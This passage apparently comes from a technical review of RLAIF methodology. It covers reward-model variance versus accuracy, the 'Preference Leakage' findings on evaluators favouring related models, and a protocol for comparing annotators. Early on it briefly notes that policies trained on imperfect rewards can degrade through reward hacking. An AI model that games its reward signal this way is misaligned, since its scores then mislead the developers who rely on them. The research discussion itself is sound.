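The reward model with a perfect ranking improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' outputs. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

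These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so they don't establish that the negative values hold generally. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs. The policies trained on imperfect rewards stopped improving earlier, and some could get worse through reward hacking. In a test of four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own reward the most, but the model was inaccurate and didn't produce the best policy.

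The annotator and the prompt affect the spread of rewards through the labels. Ties, soft labels near 0.5, and scores that cluster on one number all narrow the spread. Malik and colleagues found that language models asked to rate four answers from 1 to 10 often gave several of them the same rating. An overconfident annotator widens the spread without adding information. Reasoning may have had this effect in Google's experiment, but Lee and colleagues didn't report the spread of their rewards.

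### Evaluators related to the annotator

Comparing trained policies reliably tests an annotator only if the comparison is fair. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described how language models may favour their own answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that this favouritism can extend to other models trained on data from the evaluator or a related model. It distinguishes three cases: the model that supplies the training data and the evaluator are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family.

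In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of a small model, called a student, to imitate each set of answers, then had the large models compare the students. They calculate a leakage score for a pair of large models and their two students. For each student, they take the win rate it gets from the model it imitates, subtract the average of its win rates from both large models, and divide by that average. The leakage score is the average of the two students' results.

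Suppose GPT-4o prefers its student to Gemini's 60% of the time, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student 40% of the time. The average is 50%, GPT-4o's rate is 10 points higher, and the leakage score is 10/50 = 20%. Gemini favours its own student by the same amount. For evenly matched students, the score is roughly the percentage-point gap between the win rates the two evaluators give the same student.

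| Link between the training data and the evaluator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model, student imitates its answers | 23.6% |
| Evaluator's descendant wrote the answers | 19.3%–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| Same model, which supplied only preference labels | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to RLAIF, because GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled pairs of responses and the students trained on those labels with DPO. The leakage was much smaller than with imitation, but a bias of about five points would still exceed many of the differences between annotators in the experiments on chat models and rubrics. This figure comes from one pair of annotators and one student. In the imitation experiment, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage when paired with each other, so the effect may be smaller or absent for other annotators.

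When asked to identify their own students' answers, the evaluators did about as well as guessing. But a small classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their source. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the GPT-4o and Gemini leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting reduced it to 9.8%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and higher on writing and programming.

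The term "leakage" somewhat overstates the problem in RLAIF. A policy trained on GPT-4o's preference labels should score higher with GPT-4o than with Gemini, and that alone doesn't mean anything went wrong. It becomes an error when a developer presents GPT-4o's scores as a measure of general quality. Suppose annotator X improves a policy by four points but also teaches it a style that an evaluator related to X overrates by three points, while annotator Y improves its policy by six points. The related evaluator measures gains of seven for X and six for Y, so it ranks X first. An unrelated evaluator measures gains of four and six, so it ranks Y first.

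Li and colleagues also tried to correct the evaluator's bias. Telling the evaluator about it didn't help, but adjusting its verdicts using held-out examples reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) recommends using separate models to write and judge answers. For RLAIF, the annotator and the final evaluator should also be separate. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour the outputs of their own base model, so replacing the evaluator with a reward model doesn't guarantee independence.

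### A protocol for comparing annotators and prompts

No single measure predicts the policy reliably, so a comparison of annotators or prompts has to include trained policies. Measures that don't require training a policy can still rule out bad candidates and help explain the results. A suitable experiment would proceed as follows.

1. **Pairs.** Draw the outputs from the starting policy and shuffle their order. All annotators label the same pairs.
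2. **Annotators and wordings.** Choose at least three annotators from different families and write at least three paraphrases of each instruction. Check that all versions ask for the same kind of answer and that none reverses the question. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one prompt did reverse it.
3. **Labels.** Query each annotator in both orders and label a sample again with an identical prompt. Collect human labels for a few hundred pairs, and report agreement separately for pairs in which people preferred the longer and the shorter output.
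4. **Reward models.** Use the same base model and settings throughout. Measure accuracy and reward variance on new outputs from the starting policy.
5. **Policies.** Train several policies with different random seeds for every combination, and decide in advance which version of each policy to evaluate.
6. **Evaluation.** Compare the policies directly with one another, using people or a model from a family that supplied none of the labels. Control for length.

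Several seeds can't replace several wordings. Suppose that random seeds change a policy's score with a standard deviation of two points, and that each wording shifts it by a further 1.5 points in a way that differs between annotators. With w wordings and s seeds per wording, the standard error of the difference between two annotators is

√(2 × (1.5²/w + 2²/(w × s))).

With three wordings and three seeds each, the standard error is 1.55 points, so a difference of about three points would be convincing. With one wording and nine seeds, the number of training runs is the same, but the standard error is 2.3 points. An experimenter who considered only the variation between seeds would estimate it at 0.9 points and could mistake the effect of one phrasing for a difference between annotators.

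Testing three annotators with three wordings and three seeds takes 27 training runs, which may be feasible for a small policy but not for a large one. Comparing the labels first can avoid some of these runs. If two wordings produce almost identical labels, including their probabilities, one set of policies can serve for both. If the labels differ, even on a small share of pairs, it is worth training a separate set for each wording.
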